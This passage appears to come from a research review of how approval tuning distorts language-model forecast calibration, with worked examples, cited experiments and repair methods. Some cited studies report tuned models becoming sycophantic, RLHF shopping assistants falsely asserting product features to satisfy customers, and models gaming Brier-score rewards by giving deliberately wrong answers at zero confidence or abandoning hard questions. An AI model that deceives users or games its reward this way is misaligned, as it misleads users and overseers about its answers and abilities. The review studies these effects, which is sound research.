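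Huang and colleagues applied the method to confident replies from Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers. The scores of the two leading tokens stayed within 0.3 of each other for about the first 85% of the network. The gap then grew to more than 4 within three layers. They conclude that overconfidence emerges only in the last 15% of layers.

Correct replies followed the same course, so it is easy to read too much into the finding. In the post-trained model, the eventual first token took a permanent lead at layer 28.4 on average when the reply was wrong and at 27.3 when it was right. Even the base model's rare confident errors formed at layer 27.9. The researchers had selected only replies that ended with high confidence, which guaranteed a large final gap in every group. This network appears to reach any confident answer through late growth in that gap, and post-training makes this happen far more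 often on wrong answers.

We also can't infer that post-training altered only the last layers, because an appendix reports that predictions at layer 16, halfway through the network, were already much less spread out in the post-trained model than in the base model. The logit lens may also miss something in the middle layers, because it reads them with a step that the network learned to use on its last layer.

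Huang and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell a network's confident correct answers from its confident errors, using only its internal state. At layer 24 the classifier scored 0.781 for the base model and 0.786 after ten epochs of DPO. Heavy preference training had made the output less calibrated, but it had not erased the internal signs of which answers were likely to be wrong. This is encouraging for anyone trying to recover good probabilities from a tuned network.

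### Current models and real forecasts

There are no comparable public figures for the leading commercial models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results for nine releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose developers published scores on dozens of other benchmarks. Their review is illustrative rather than exhaustive, and it omits the newest models. But outsiders can't produce these figures for closed models, because the developers don't release the base versions.

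*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested whether the finished versions of GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 could judge which scientific hypotheses the evidence would support. Both ranked the hypotheses quite well, with scores of 0.737 and 0.752, but their Brier scores were no better than if they had given every hypothesis a probability of 0.5. Their stated probabilities leaned away from the true base rate of 0.5 and took only a handful of distinct values. Telling the models the base rate helped somewhat. Without the base versions, we can't tell whether post-training caused the models to give poor probabilities despite ranking the hypotheses well.

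Forecasts of real events come closest to the case of drug X. *Are language models good at making predictions?* (dynomight, 2023) reports an early test of GPT-4 on about 5,000 questions from Manifold, a prediction market where anyone can post a question. GPT-4 was overconfident at both ends of the scale. Events to which it gave a 20% chance happened 35% to 40% of the time, and events to which it gave 80% happened 60% to 75% of the time. However, many of the questions were hopeless to forecast, such as whether an unnamed person would reach a New York airport by two o'clock.

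More recent models look better, but most of those tested in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) were still overconfident, especially at high probabilities. OpenAI's o3 had a Brier score of 0.135, compared with 0.149 for the crowd baseline. GPT-4.1 was close to calibrated up to about 70% and much too confident above that. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters gave near certainty to events that happened half the time.

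Some tuned models are underconfident rather than overconfident. When asked to forecast as a narrative, two Claude Sonnet models gave about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. A commenter on dynomight's post quoted a study of a 2023 forecasting tournament in which GPT-4 did not do significantly better than answering 50% to every question. Another commenter, gwern, noticed that GPT-4's forecasts clustered around 60% and suspected that tuning had made it "mealy-mouthed".

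Hedging of this kind doesn't contradict the evidence of sharpening, because these forecasts are stated confidences. Suppose a base model would write "50%" in four replies out of ten, "60%" in three and "70%" in three. Sharpening makes "50%" more frequent but doesn't push the number towards 0 or 100. If raters also like caution about the future, approval tuning could favour "50%" directly. The same network could then assign far too much probability to the token "yes" while writing a forecast that is far too close to 50%. The Claude result also depended on the prompt, so we can't attribute it to training alone.

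Base models may not state good forecasts either. Another commenter on dynomight's post, Sune, pointed out that next-token training teaches a model to write the number a person would have written there. Those numbers will be calibrated only if the people who wrote the training text were, so even a comparison of stated forecasts before and after tuning would start from an uncertain baseline.

Showing models the market price can also spoil the measurement, because the test then measures how well a model copies the price. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) reports that all the models it tested, from a small untrained model to Claude Opus 4.5, moved towards the crowd's forecast when they could see the current price on a prediction market, but did not reliably beat it.

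None of these forecasting tests compared a tuned model with its base version. One reader asked dynomight why he hadn't used the token probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the written forecast. For a predictor whose output is a token probability, we would want to compare those probabilities in the tuned and base models, on questions whose answers nobody knew when the models were trained.

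## How tuning an explanation changes a probability through shared weights

Nearly all measurements so far come from models whose training rewarded whole replies. If raters judged only the explanation of a forecast the model had already made, the effect on later forecasts would depend on how much the weights used to write explanations overlap with those used to compute forecasts.

### What one training step does

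Let f be the log-odds of the forecast on some statement, and let L be the approval loss on an explanation. Each has a gradient, ∇f and ∇L, with one entry for every weight in the network. A training step with step size η moves each weight by −η times its entry in ∇L. To a first approximation, the forecast's log-odds then change by

−η × (∇f · ∇L).

The dot is an inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. A weight contributes only if it affects both the forecast and the explanation. If raising such a weight would increase both the forecast and the raters' approval, the step pushes the forecast up.

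The approximation leaves out terms that shrink with the square of the step size. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, derives a version for reinforcement learning and treats those terms as negligible because RLHF normally uses small steps. A similar formula by Ren and Sutherland gives the change in every token's log-probability on one prompt after training on another, with a separate factor for how similarly the network's weights respond to the two prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies this formula to first tokens.

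The inner product can be zero by chance for a particular statement. A developer can guarantee that it is zero for every statement in two ways. The first is to give the predictor and the explanation layer separate weights, so that each weight's entry is zero in at least one of the two gradients. The second is to block the gradient. The explanation layer can still read the predictor's internal state, but the training program treats that state as a fixed input, so tuning the explanation doesn't change the weights that produced it.

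Training takes thousands of steps, and the gradients change along the way, so a forecast that tuning doesn't affect at the first step may be affected by the hundredth. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that earlier work mostly assumed that fine-tuning stays close enough to the starting weights for the initial gradients to remain a good guide. It shows that a penalty on moving away from the pretrained model can keep this assumption approximately true. Without such a penalty, the formula predicts the direction in which a forecast first moves more reliably than it predicts the final value.

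### A network with one shared weight

Suppose a network has a single weight w, which controls how heavily it counts the results of drug trials. It forecasts the approval of drug X with log-odds of 0.85w. When w is 1, the forecast probability is 0.70, which we'll assume is correct. The explanation layer uses the same weight to choose between a confident draft and a cautious one. The log-odds of choosing the confident draft are w, so when w is 1, the layer chooses it 73% of the time.

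Raters always prefer the confident draft. The approval loss is then −log σ(w), where σ turns log-odds into a probability, and its gradient at w = 1 is −0.27. The gradient of the forecast's log-odds is 0.85. With a step size of 0.1, one step changes those log-odds by

−0.1 × 0.85 × (−0.27) = 0.023,

which moves the forecast from 0.70 to about 0.705. After about 22 steps, w reaches 1.5. The network now chooses the confident draft 82% of the time, and its forecast has log-odds of 1.275, or a probability of 0.78. The raters never saw the forecast change, and the network received no new evidence about the drug.

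Other forecasts that depend on w change too. A drug's forecast of 0.30 falls to 0.22, while a forecast of 0.50 stays the same. The change sharpens the forecasts as a temperature of two-thirds would.

If the two layers instead shared a general optimism term, which the network adds to the log-odds of every approval, raising it by 0.5 would move a forecast of 0.70 to 0.79 and one of 0.30 to 0.41. Whether a leak sharpens forecasts or shifts them all in the same direction therefore depends on what the layers share as well as on the raters' preferences.

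Tuning changes the forecast less if the explanation layer has weights of its own. Suppose the log-odds of the confident draft are w + v, where v is a private weight that starts at zero. Both weights have the same gradient, so each contributes half of the change. The explanations change exactly as much as before, but w rises only to 1.25 and the forecast to 0.74. With nine private weights, the forecast rises only to 0.71. A large network could learn a new tone this way with hardly any change to its forecasts.

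### How much real networks overlap

A language model's forecasts and explanations share at least the weights of its last layer, which converts the network's internal state into a score for every possible token. Tomihari separates the effect of training on this layer from its effect on all the earlier ones.

For the last layer, we can work out what happens to a yes-or-no forecast. Suppose an explanation earns a reward r and contains the token t, at a point where the model gave "yes" a probability of π_yes and "no" a probability of π_no. Let s be the inner product of the network's internal states at that point and at the forecast. The log-odds of "yes" over "no" in the forecast then change by

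η · r · s · (a − π_yes + π_no),

where a is 1 if t is "yes", −1 if t is "no" and 0 for any other token.

If s is positive, rewarding an explanation that opens with "Yes, approval looks likely" also raises the probability of "yes" in the forecast. Tomihari found that s tends to be positive. The average cosine similarity between the internal states of different samples (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles) was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, and even the lowest values were slightly above zero. Rewarding the word "strong" has almost no effect by this route, provided that neither "yes" nor "no" was a likely word at that point. A developer could therefore remove most of this route's effect by having the predictor answer with tokens that never occur in explanations. The explanation and the forecast would still share the earlier layers, whose contribution is much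 harder to work out.

Tomihari also argues that positive rewards sharpen a model's output, because the model mostly samples tokens that are already likely and training then reinforces them. But this sharpens output systematically only if likely tokens also tend to get higher rewards, as they would from raters who prefer typical text. If every reply got the same reward, the effects would cancel on average, because the model samples likely tokens more often but each such sample changes the weights less. In his experiment, a Pythia model trained against a general reward model became steadily more certain of its first token, but he didn't test calibration.

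DPO also pushes down the probability of rejected explanations. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on how training examples affect one another, this downward push can spread to the model's confidence on other inputs. The thesis suggests, as an intuition, that the distribution becomes more peaked overall.

### Why a KL penalty on explanations does not protect forecasts

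RLHF normally includes a KL penalty, but training computes this penalty only on the training prompts. In the objective that Tomihari analyses, for instance, the KL term is an average over those prompts. If they all ask for explanations, the penalty measures only how far the explanations have moved and doesn't directly limit changes to the forecasts.

In the toy network with a private weight, the penalty can be zero even when the forecast changes. If w rises by 0.5 and v falls by 0.5, the log-odds of the confident draft are still 1, so the explanations have the same distribution as before and the penalty is zero, but the forecast rises from 0.70 to 0.78.

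Preference training wouldn't take this toy network to that point, because it moves w and v in the same direction. In practice, a strong penalty probably reduces leaks by keeping the updates small. But if something else, such as noise in the preferences or training on another task, moves the shared weights in a direction that doesn't change the explanations, the penalty won't move the weights back.

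If the model instead writes its forecast as part of the reply that raters judge, the penalty covers the forecast, but so does the reward. The penalty adds up over the whole reply, and moving a forecast from 0.70 to 0.78 adds only about 0.017 to it. Changes in wording across a few hundred words of explanation could easily add far more.

### Interference in other shared networks

Researchers who train AI systems to play video games have dealt with a similar problem for years. These systems have a policy, which chooses actions and is trained to earn reward, and a value function, which predicts how much reward will follow and is scored on squared error. Developers often use one network for both.

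In *Phasic Policy Gradient* (2020), Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues argue that when a policy and a value function share weights, training one can interfere with the other. Their method keeps the two in separate networks and periodically transfers what the value function has learned to the policy's network. It learned faster than PPO in nearly all the games they tried. Not all of this speedup came from reduced interference, because the separation also let them train the value function more times on the same data. Sharing weights had advantages too, since they found it critical in these games for the policy to benefit from what the value function had learned.

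A version with a single network did almost as well. It blocked the value function's gradient at the last shared layer while the policy was learning. This is good evidence that blocking a gradient can replace separate networks, but the block only kept the value function's training from disturbing the policy. The policy's gradient still passed through the shared layers and could change the value function's predictions, which is the problem this report addresses.

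Cobbe and colleagues also used a KL term during the transfer phases and measured it on the policy, the output they wanted to preserve. Performance still suffered when these phases came too often, and they suspect interference was the cause.

Raters disagree with one another, so approval data are noisy, and noise in one task can also harm performance on another that shares its weights. *DNA* (2022) trained a small network on two tasks at once, adding more and more noise to one while holding the noise in the other fixed. At low levels the tasks didn't interfere, but enough noise in the first worsened performance on the second. This did not happen when each task had its own network. By analogy, inconsistent preferences could make forecasts less accurate even without biasing them in any particular direction.

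A related result helps predict which forecasts are most at risk. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared adapting image classifiers by training the whole network with training only a new last layer. Average accuracy on familiar kinds of images was 85% when the whole network was trained and 83% when only the last layer was, but on unfamiliar kinds it was 59% and 66%. In the paper's mathematical model, training the whole network changes its features only for inputs that overlap with the training data. The last layer adapts to the changed features and then fits badly with the unchanged ones.

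In our case the mismatch would run the other way if training on explanations changed the features while the part that reads out the forecast stayed fixed. In the same mathematical model, this would put forecasts that resemble the explanations at risk but leave unrelated forecasts unaffected. An explanation of why drug X may win approval, for example, overlaps heavily with the question of whether it will. However, the experiments by Kumar and colleagues measured accuracy rather than calibration, and image classifiers may not be a good guide to how training distorts a language model's features.

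### The nearest evidence from language models

Xiao and colleagues (2025) argue that preference collapse spreads from one kind of output to another. They observe that a model trained on pairs of free-text replies is also one-sided on pairs it has never seen and on multiple-choice questions, where it strongly favours one letter, correct or not. They tested four released models on a mixture of general, medical and science questions and found expected calibration errors between 0.142 and 0.201.

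These results are consistent with a leak but can't establish one. The researchers chose the four models partly because they were badly calibrated, and excluded the official Llama-3.1-8B, which showed decent calibration in their tests. The preferences also concerned whole replies, some of which would have answered factual questions. Vicuna-7B, the best calibrated of the four, may not belong in the group. The paper lists it as an RLHF model but describes only fine-tuning on about 125,000 user-shared conversations, which is SFT.

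*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) comes closer to changing the wording alone. The researchers had existing replies rewritten with more empathy and reassurance, with instructions to preserve every factual detail, then trained models on the rewrites. The models became less reliable and more sycophantic (inclined to agree with the user). Training on tone can evidently change the content of answers. We can't infer how far the token probabilities moved, because a model can start giving a worse answer while its probabilities on a separate true-or-false question stay the same.

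An experiment in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that kind of split, which is evidence against a large effect through the shared weights. The experiment studied shopping assistants before and after RLHF that rewarded user satisfaction. When a Llama-3-8B assistant had no information about whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, it claimed that the feature was present 20.9% of the time before RLHF and 84.5% afterwards. When its information showed that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

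The researchers also asked the models multiple-choice questions about the same features and recorded the token probabilities. After RLHF, what the assistants told customers diverged from these probabilities. Liang and colleagues conclude that RLHF mainly changed what the models asserted and did less damage to the calibration of the underlying probabilities. If they are right, training can transform a model's text while leaving much of its predictive ability intact.

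However, their summary measure can't rule out a leak, because it is based on the correlation between the token probabilities and the claims, which stays the same if every probability rises by 0.1 or moves halfway towards 0.5. The task was also easier than forecasting, because the assistants could often look up the answer in a product table.

Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, came even closer to testing for leaks by rewarding one kind of output and measuring calibration on another. Qwen3-8B answered trivia questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. It earned 1 point for agreeing, lost 1 for contradicting the user and got 0.2 for anything else, plus a bonus of up to 0.5 for words such as "certainly" and "definitely". Sahoo then measured the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters on 1,000 MMLU questions.

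| Version | ECE | 95% interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.097 | 0.075 to 0.126 | 55.6% |
| After SFT on correct trivia answers | 0.099 | 0.081 to 0.130 | 53.9% |
| After rewards for agreement and certainty | 0.103 | 0.082 to 0.135 | 54.9% |

ECE was only 0.006 higher with the rewards, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 38% of the time (p = 0.38). This result is too imprecise to show that the forecasts are unaffected. Each interval is about 0.05 wide, roughly eight times the difference, so the data are compatible with no effect on calibration and also with one several times larger than the estimate. Sahoo calculates that detecting a difference of 0.006 reliably would take 5,000 to 10,000 questions.

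The training was also weak, with a single run of 750 steps that changed only a low-rank adapter. Before training, the model corrected the user in two of the three replies that Sahoo sampled, so there were few examples of agreement to reinforce. The program that scored agreement gave the point to any reply that contained the user's wrong answer and avoided a short list of words such as "wrong" and "actually", so a tactful correction could receive the full reward. Sahoo infers from a rising training loss that the model changed, but the loss doesn't measure how often the model had begun to agree with the user.

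ECE is a poor tool for detecting a leak. A leak is a change in the forecast, so we can ask the model the same question before and after training and subtract one token probability from the other. We don't need to know the right answer, and neither number has sampling noise. A thousand questions would be enough to measure even a very small average change. We need outcomes and ECE only to find out whether the change did any harm.

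### A direct test

None of these experiments rewards explanations alone and then compares the forecasts. Doing so would not be especially difficult with an open model. Researchers would start with a model that gives reasonably calibrated probabilities for "yes" on several thousand statements about events after its training data ends. For some of the statements, they would put the model's forecast in a prompt and sample two explanations of it. Raters would choose between the two, and the training loss would cover only the words of the explanation. The researchers would then collect all the forecasts again, using the original forecasting prompts.

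Several versions of the training would be needed to interpret the result:

| Training | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Raters prefer confident explanations | Measures the leak from a typical preference |
| Raters prefer cautious explanations | Should move forecasts the opposite way if tone causes the leak |
| Preferences assigned at random | Measures drift from noise and from training as such |
| SFT on the preferred explanations | Separates the effect of the text from that of the preference objective |
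| Explanations trained in a separate copy of the network | Should change no forecast, so any change exposes a mistake in the set-up |

Plotting the new log-odds against the old would show what kind of leak had occurred. A slope above 1 means sharpening, and a constant difference means a shift. Including both each statement and its opposite would help explain a shift. Greater optimism about drugs would raise the forecast that the agency will approve drug X and lower the forecast that the agency will reject it, while a general preference for the word "yes" would raise both.

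The held-out statements should include some on the same subjects as the explanations and some on unrelated ones, since the work on image classifiers suggests that tuning is more likely to harm the related forecasts. The researchers would also have to train each version several times. They can read the forecasts of any one trained model exactly, but training again with the examples in a different order could affect the forecasts differently.

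A leak could be real but too small to matter. If the true probability is 0.70, a forecast of 0.72 adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier score, while the toy network's 0.78 adds about 0.006. Developers would most like to know whether they can predict a harmful leak. Before any training, the researchers could compute ∇f · ∇L for each statement, then later check whether it predicted which forecasts moved and in which direction. If so, a developer could use the same calculation to screen a set of preference data before training a larger model on it.

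## Repairing calibration while the weights stay shared

If approval tuning has made a predictor overconfident, the developer can address this without giving the predictor its own weights. The developer can correct the probabilities after the network produces them, train the network again, or change what the tuning rewards.

### Rescaling the output

Temperature scaling is the easiest repair. It divides each option's score by a number T before the scores become probabilities, and the developer picks the T that gives the lowest log loss on questions with known answers. For a yes-or-no forecast, this divides the log-odds by T.

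Suppose the tuned predictor's forecasts of 0.90 came true 75% of the time, and its forecasts of 0.20 came true a third of the time. A probability of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1, and 0.75 means 3 to 1. Setting T to 2 takes the square root of the odds, so it turns 0.90 into 0.75. It also turns odds of 1 to 4 into 1 to 2, so 0.20 becomes 0.33 and both groups are calibrated. The log loss on the first group falls from 0.655 to 0.562. The method fits only one number, so it doesn't need many resolved statements. It never changes which answer gets the highest probability, so accuracy stays the same.

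Temperature scaling with a single T fails when tuning has distorted some topics more than others. For example, tuning might distort only medical forecasts, so that forecasts of 0.90 come true 75% of the time in medicine but still 90% of the time in sport. If half of the resolved statements at that level come from each topic, forecasts of 0.90 come true 82.5% of the time overall. A T of about 1.42 lowers 0.90 to 0.825, which removes the pooled calibration error at that level. But the medical forecasts are still 7.5 percentage points too high, and the sports forecasts are now 7.5 points too low.

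Matrix scaling is more flexible. It multiplies the list of option scores by a matrix and adds a constant to each result, which means fitting 20 numbers for a four-option question. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that it overfitted when there were hundreds of classes. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, use a simpler form that gives each option i its own temperature and constant:

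new score = old score / τᵢ + lᵢ.

The constants can undo a uniform shift in the log-odds, which a temperature cannot. But the shift caused by raters who like good news changes direction with the meaning of the statement, and the formula can't correct for that because its only input is the scores. A developer could sort statements into welcome, unwelcome and neutral groups and fit a correction for each. That would require enough resolved statements in every group and a reliable way to sort new ones. Sorting may be difficult because the same news can be welcome to some people and unwelcome to others, as when a treatment's approval is good for patients but bad for a competitor's shareholders.

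Jin and colleagues measured how well a temperature fitted on one dataset works on another. They tested four preference-tuned models on a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, with temperatures fitted either to general instruction data or to questions from the same collection. The table gives the ECE.

| Model | No correction | Temperature from instruction data | Temperature from exam questions |
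|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu) | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

The repair works very well with matching data, but it made two of the four models worse when the data was wrong. A single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of Anthropic's model on three evaluations, but that was therefore a fairly lucky case, or at least one we can't count on.

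### Asking the model for a number

A developer can also ignore the token probabilities and ask the model to state its confidence, which requires no training or labelled data. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that the confidences RLHF models stated were typically better calibrated than their token probabilities.

Other studies have not consistently found that advantage. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards and tested it on five sets of competition-style problems. The ECE was 0.372 for stated confidence and 0.248 for the probability of the token sequence. In a similar experiment by Damani and colleagues, the two were almost equal, at 0.37 and 0.36. Damani's group attributes the high token probabilities to the model having already reached its answer while reasoning. These models were trained for correctness, so the results don't contradict Tian's, but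 they suggest that stated confidence isn't a reliable substitute for a miscalibrated token probability.

The type of question matters even more. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, asked twelve models from 2024 and 2025 to answer questions and state their confidence. ECE ranged from 2.6% to 14.2% on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, and from 49.0% to 84.2% on SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts. GPT-4o had an ECE of 3.5% on MedQA and 70.5% on SimpleQA, so a developer who had tested it only on medical exams would have thought it very well calibrated.

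Wu and colleagues also score models with a rule that penalizes confident mistakes. A correct answer with stated confidence s earns s, and a wrong one earns s + ln(1 − s), so a mistake at 90% confidence scores −1.40. A model that always stated zero confidence would score 0, and all twelve models scored below that on SimpleQA. Asking for three candidate answers with probabilities, and keeping the most probable, improved the scores of all five models on which the researchers tried it. Llama 3.3 70B rose from −2.97 to −0.25, with little change in accuracy. Perhaps writing down rival answers makes it harder for a model to give one of them 95%. All five scores were still negative, so under this rule users would have done better to discard every answer.

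Telling a model to express uncertainty is less effective. When Huang and colleagues did this with Llama-3-8B, it removed 5.6% of the model's confident errors but kept only 65.2% of its correct answers. The best of the five methods they tried that required no retraining removed 8.3% of the confident errors.

Stated confidence can be rescaled too. Wu and colleagues fitted a rising curve to held-out SimpleQA questions and used it to correct the stated figures of five models. ECE fell from between 61% and 89% to between 1.5% and 6.0%. This looks like a spectacular repair, but their other score suggests that there was little left to repair. After correction the five models scored between 0.00 and 0.03. If each model had simply stated its overall accuracy a for every question, its expected score would have been

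a + (1 − a)·ln(1 − a),

which comes to between 0.004 and 0.021 for these models. The corrected confidences were hardly more useful than a constant, much like the forecaster who gave 0.55 to every drug.

For a predictor there is a further objection: raters read a stated forecast, so approval tuning acts on it directly.

### Retraining on known answers

If no correction to the output is good enough, the developer can change the weights again. In 2025, Xiao and colleagues proposed a method called calibration-aware fine-tuning. They trained a low-rank adapter for each preference-tuned model to produce the correct letter on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from three exam datasets, using ordinary log loss for five epochs. Log loss restores the training signal that preference tuning had replaced, so the theory about unused improvements gives some reason to expect the method to work.

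The table gives the ECE on 2,000 other questions from the same datasets and on 2,000 from ARC-Challenge, a science exam not used in training.

| Model | Same datasets: untreated | Temperature | Fine-tuned | ARC: untreated | Temperature | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
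| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

On the same datasets, fine-tuning cut the ECE from 14.22–20.10% to 2.39–6.51% and beat temperature scaling every time. But on the new exam, temperature scaling was slightly better for two of the four models. The fine-tuned models also kept most of the gains from preference training. GPT-4 preferred their replies to those of the untreated models between 46% and 62% of the time.

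A later experiment casts doubt on how robust the repair is. Jin and colleagues, all but one of whom had worked on the 2025 paper, re-ran it on the same four models with 2,000 exam questions. ECE on matching questions was about 0.24 for every model, which for three of them is worse than the untreated figures in the same paper. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points in the original experiment and by 5 to 12 in the re-run, so the re-run probably trained the models harder on a small set of answers. A model that has begun to memorise its training questions becomes overconfident on new ones, as the old image classifiers did. If so, the method depends on stopping early, and a developer needs a second set of resolved statements to know when to stop.

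Xiao and colleagues also claim that beyond a certain accuracy, a model must give up some calibration. They define this threshold as the highest accuracy a model can reach with an ECE of zero, so any model above it has some calibration error by definition. Where the threshold lies for any real network is unknown, and they list this as an open problem. Their evidence is a second version of the method, which also trains on the wording of the questions. It raised the Llama model's accuracy from 62% to 83% on the same datasets but left its ECE at 0.090, and they place this model above the threshold.

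I don't think this establishes a general trade-off.

 

If a model assigns 95% to a set of answers and 83% of them are right, changing the 95% to 83% removes the gap. The answers stay the same as long as the chosen option still has the highest probability. Fine-tuning may well improve accuracy while worsening calibration, but a developer can usually correct the probabilities afterwards. The extra accuracy did not carry over to ARC-Challenge, so the 3,000 questions seem to have taught the model something specific to those datasets.

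Jin and colleagues propose a different kind of retraining, which makes the model's predictions as spread out as possible on held-out questions while keeping the training loss low. On unfamiliar exam questions, it lowered the ECE of all four models, to between 0.038 and 0.105. But spreading predictions out doesn't always calibrate them. The method suits overconfident models and would harm an underconfident one. For Mistral on matching questions, it left the ECE at 0.253, whereas temperature scaling achieved 0.056.

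### Changing what preferences reward

The repairs so far clean up after approval tuning. Leng and colleagues try to prevent some of the damage by correcting the reward model's taste for high stated confidence. Their first method takes existing preference pairs and attaches a random high or low confidence rating to each reply. It then trains the reward model further, so that it favours the high rating on the preferred reply and the low rating on the rejected one. Their second method leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence s (from 0 to 1) from the reply, obtains a reward r for the rest, and pays

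r + 2·(r − average r)·(s − 0.5).

A reply with a stated confidence of 0.9 gains an extra 0.8 if it scores 1 above the running average and loses 0.8 if it scores 1 below it.

Neither method needs an answer key, so both can work on questions whose answers nobody knows. But both treat a reply that raters like as if it were correct. If raters like to hear that drug X will be approved, the model learns to be confident that it will be.

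Another weakness of the second formula is that it is linear in s, so a model that predicts it will beat the average does best by stating 100%, and one that predicts it will fall short does best by stating 0%. This is the linear score in another form, and it gives the model no incentive to state 70%. The first method doesn't train the model to distinguish 70% from 90% either, since it treats all its random high ratings, from 7 to 10, alike.

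Leng and colleagues nevertheless report lower ECE than ordinary PPO on both model families they tested, with similar accuracy. On GSM8K, the first method reduced Llama3-8B's ECE by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. Ordinary PPO had an ECE of 0.884 on these problems when the model answered without reasoning, so an improvement of that size would leave most of the error. These results also concern stated confidence rather than token probabilities.

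Huang and colleagues change DPO instead. DPO's usual loss keeps falling as the margin between two answers widens, so they stop rewarding the margin once it reaches a cap. Their loss for a pair is

−log σ(min(βΔ, M)), with M = 3.8 · exp(−H / log V).

H is the entropy of the reference model's prediction and V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. The cap falls from 3.8 when the reference model is certain to 1.4 when it gives every token the same probability. This method, like Leng's, needs only the preference pairs.

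Over a single epoch, the cap removed only 2.4% to 10.8% of confident errors, depending on the starting model. This may be because the cap is loose. With β at 0.1, a cap of 3.8 lets Δ grow to 38. The cap helped more in the ten-epoch stress test on Mistral-7B. After the eighth epoch, there were 1,559 confident errors with the cap, 35.3% fewer than the 2,409 with ordinary DPO. Accuracy stayed at about 47.6% with the cap but dropped to 43.8% with ordinary DPO.

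The capped model's ECE still rose, from 0.279 after one epoch to 0.363 after ten, compared with 0.410 for ordinary DPO. Accuracy hardly changed, so if the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence must have risen from about 76% to 84%. The cap kept confidence in some wrong answers below 95%, but it didn't stop confidence from rising overall. This is unsurprising, because the formula for M doesn't depend on how often the model is right.

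### Paying for an accurate forecast

Reinforcement learning can reward calibration directly if the reward includes a proper score. Damani and colleagues ask a model for an answer and a stated confidence q, and pay it

1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer, and −q² for a wrong one.

This is one point for correctness, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

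p² − (q − p)².

The second term is smallest when q equals p, so the model gets the highest reward by reporting its confidence honestly. Its reward is then p², which increases with p, so it also does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

The balance between the two terms is delicate. With the Brier score alone, a model that accurately states its probability p of being correct has an expected score of −p(1 − p), so it can get a perfect score of zero by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed that models learn to do this. Training Qwen2.5-3B with the Brier score or log loss alone reduced its accuracy to almost zero on every dataset.

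With the Brier term doubled, a model that reports its true probability of being correct, p, gets an expected reward of 2p² − p. This is negative whenever p is below one half, so the model gets a higher reward by giving up on hard questions. On a version of HotpotQA (questions that require combining several passages) with some of the passages removed, accuracy on the hardest questions was 21.0% with a reward for correctness only, 20.3% with one Brier term and 9.6% with two. Some models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

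A predictor that assesses a fixed statement can't improve its score this way, which makes forecasting easier in this respect than question answering. Whether the agency approves drug X doesn't depend on what the model writes, so the developer can use the Brier score or log loss with no separate reward for correctness.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, again with some passages missing. ECE was 0.37 after ordinary training for correctness and 0.03 when the reward included the Brier term. The change in reward accounts for most of the improvement. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its own uncertainty lowered its ECE only to 0.34, while the model trained with the new reward had an ECE of 0.09 even when the researchers told it to skip that analysis.

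Others have since repeated the method, including Ma and colleagues and Lee and Lee (2026, *RL-ARC*). Each row of the table gives the figure for ordinary training on correctness first, then the figure for training with the Brier term.

| Experiment | Test questions | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA, as in training | 0.37 → 0.03 | 63.0% → 62.1% |
| | Six other datasets | 0.46 → 0.21 | 53.9% → 56.2% |
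| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics, as in training | 0.40 → 0.22 | 56.9% → 54.8% |
| | Six other datasets | 0.50 → 0.20 | 47.6% → 46.0% |
| Lee and Lee, Llama-8B | Mathematics, as in training | 0.35 → 0.29 | 59.5% → 52.1% |
| | Six other datasets | 0.53 → 0.28 | 40.5% → 42.1% |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics, as in training | 0.37 → 0.14 | 57.4% → 56.5% |

The improvement in calibration replicates every time, but the original error of 0.03 does not. On unfamiliar questions the remaining error is between 0.20 and 0.28, which is too high for a forecaster. Accuracy usually falls by a point or two, though the Llama model lost seven. The fall from 40.0% to 32.8% that Ma and colleagues emphasize on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, amounts to only about two problems, because the test has 30.

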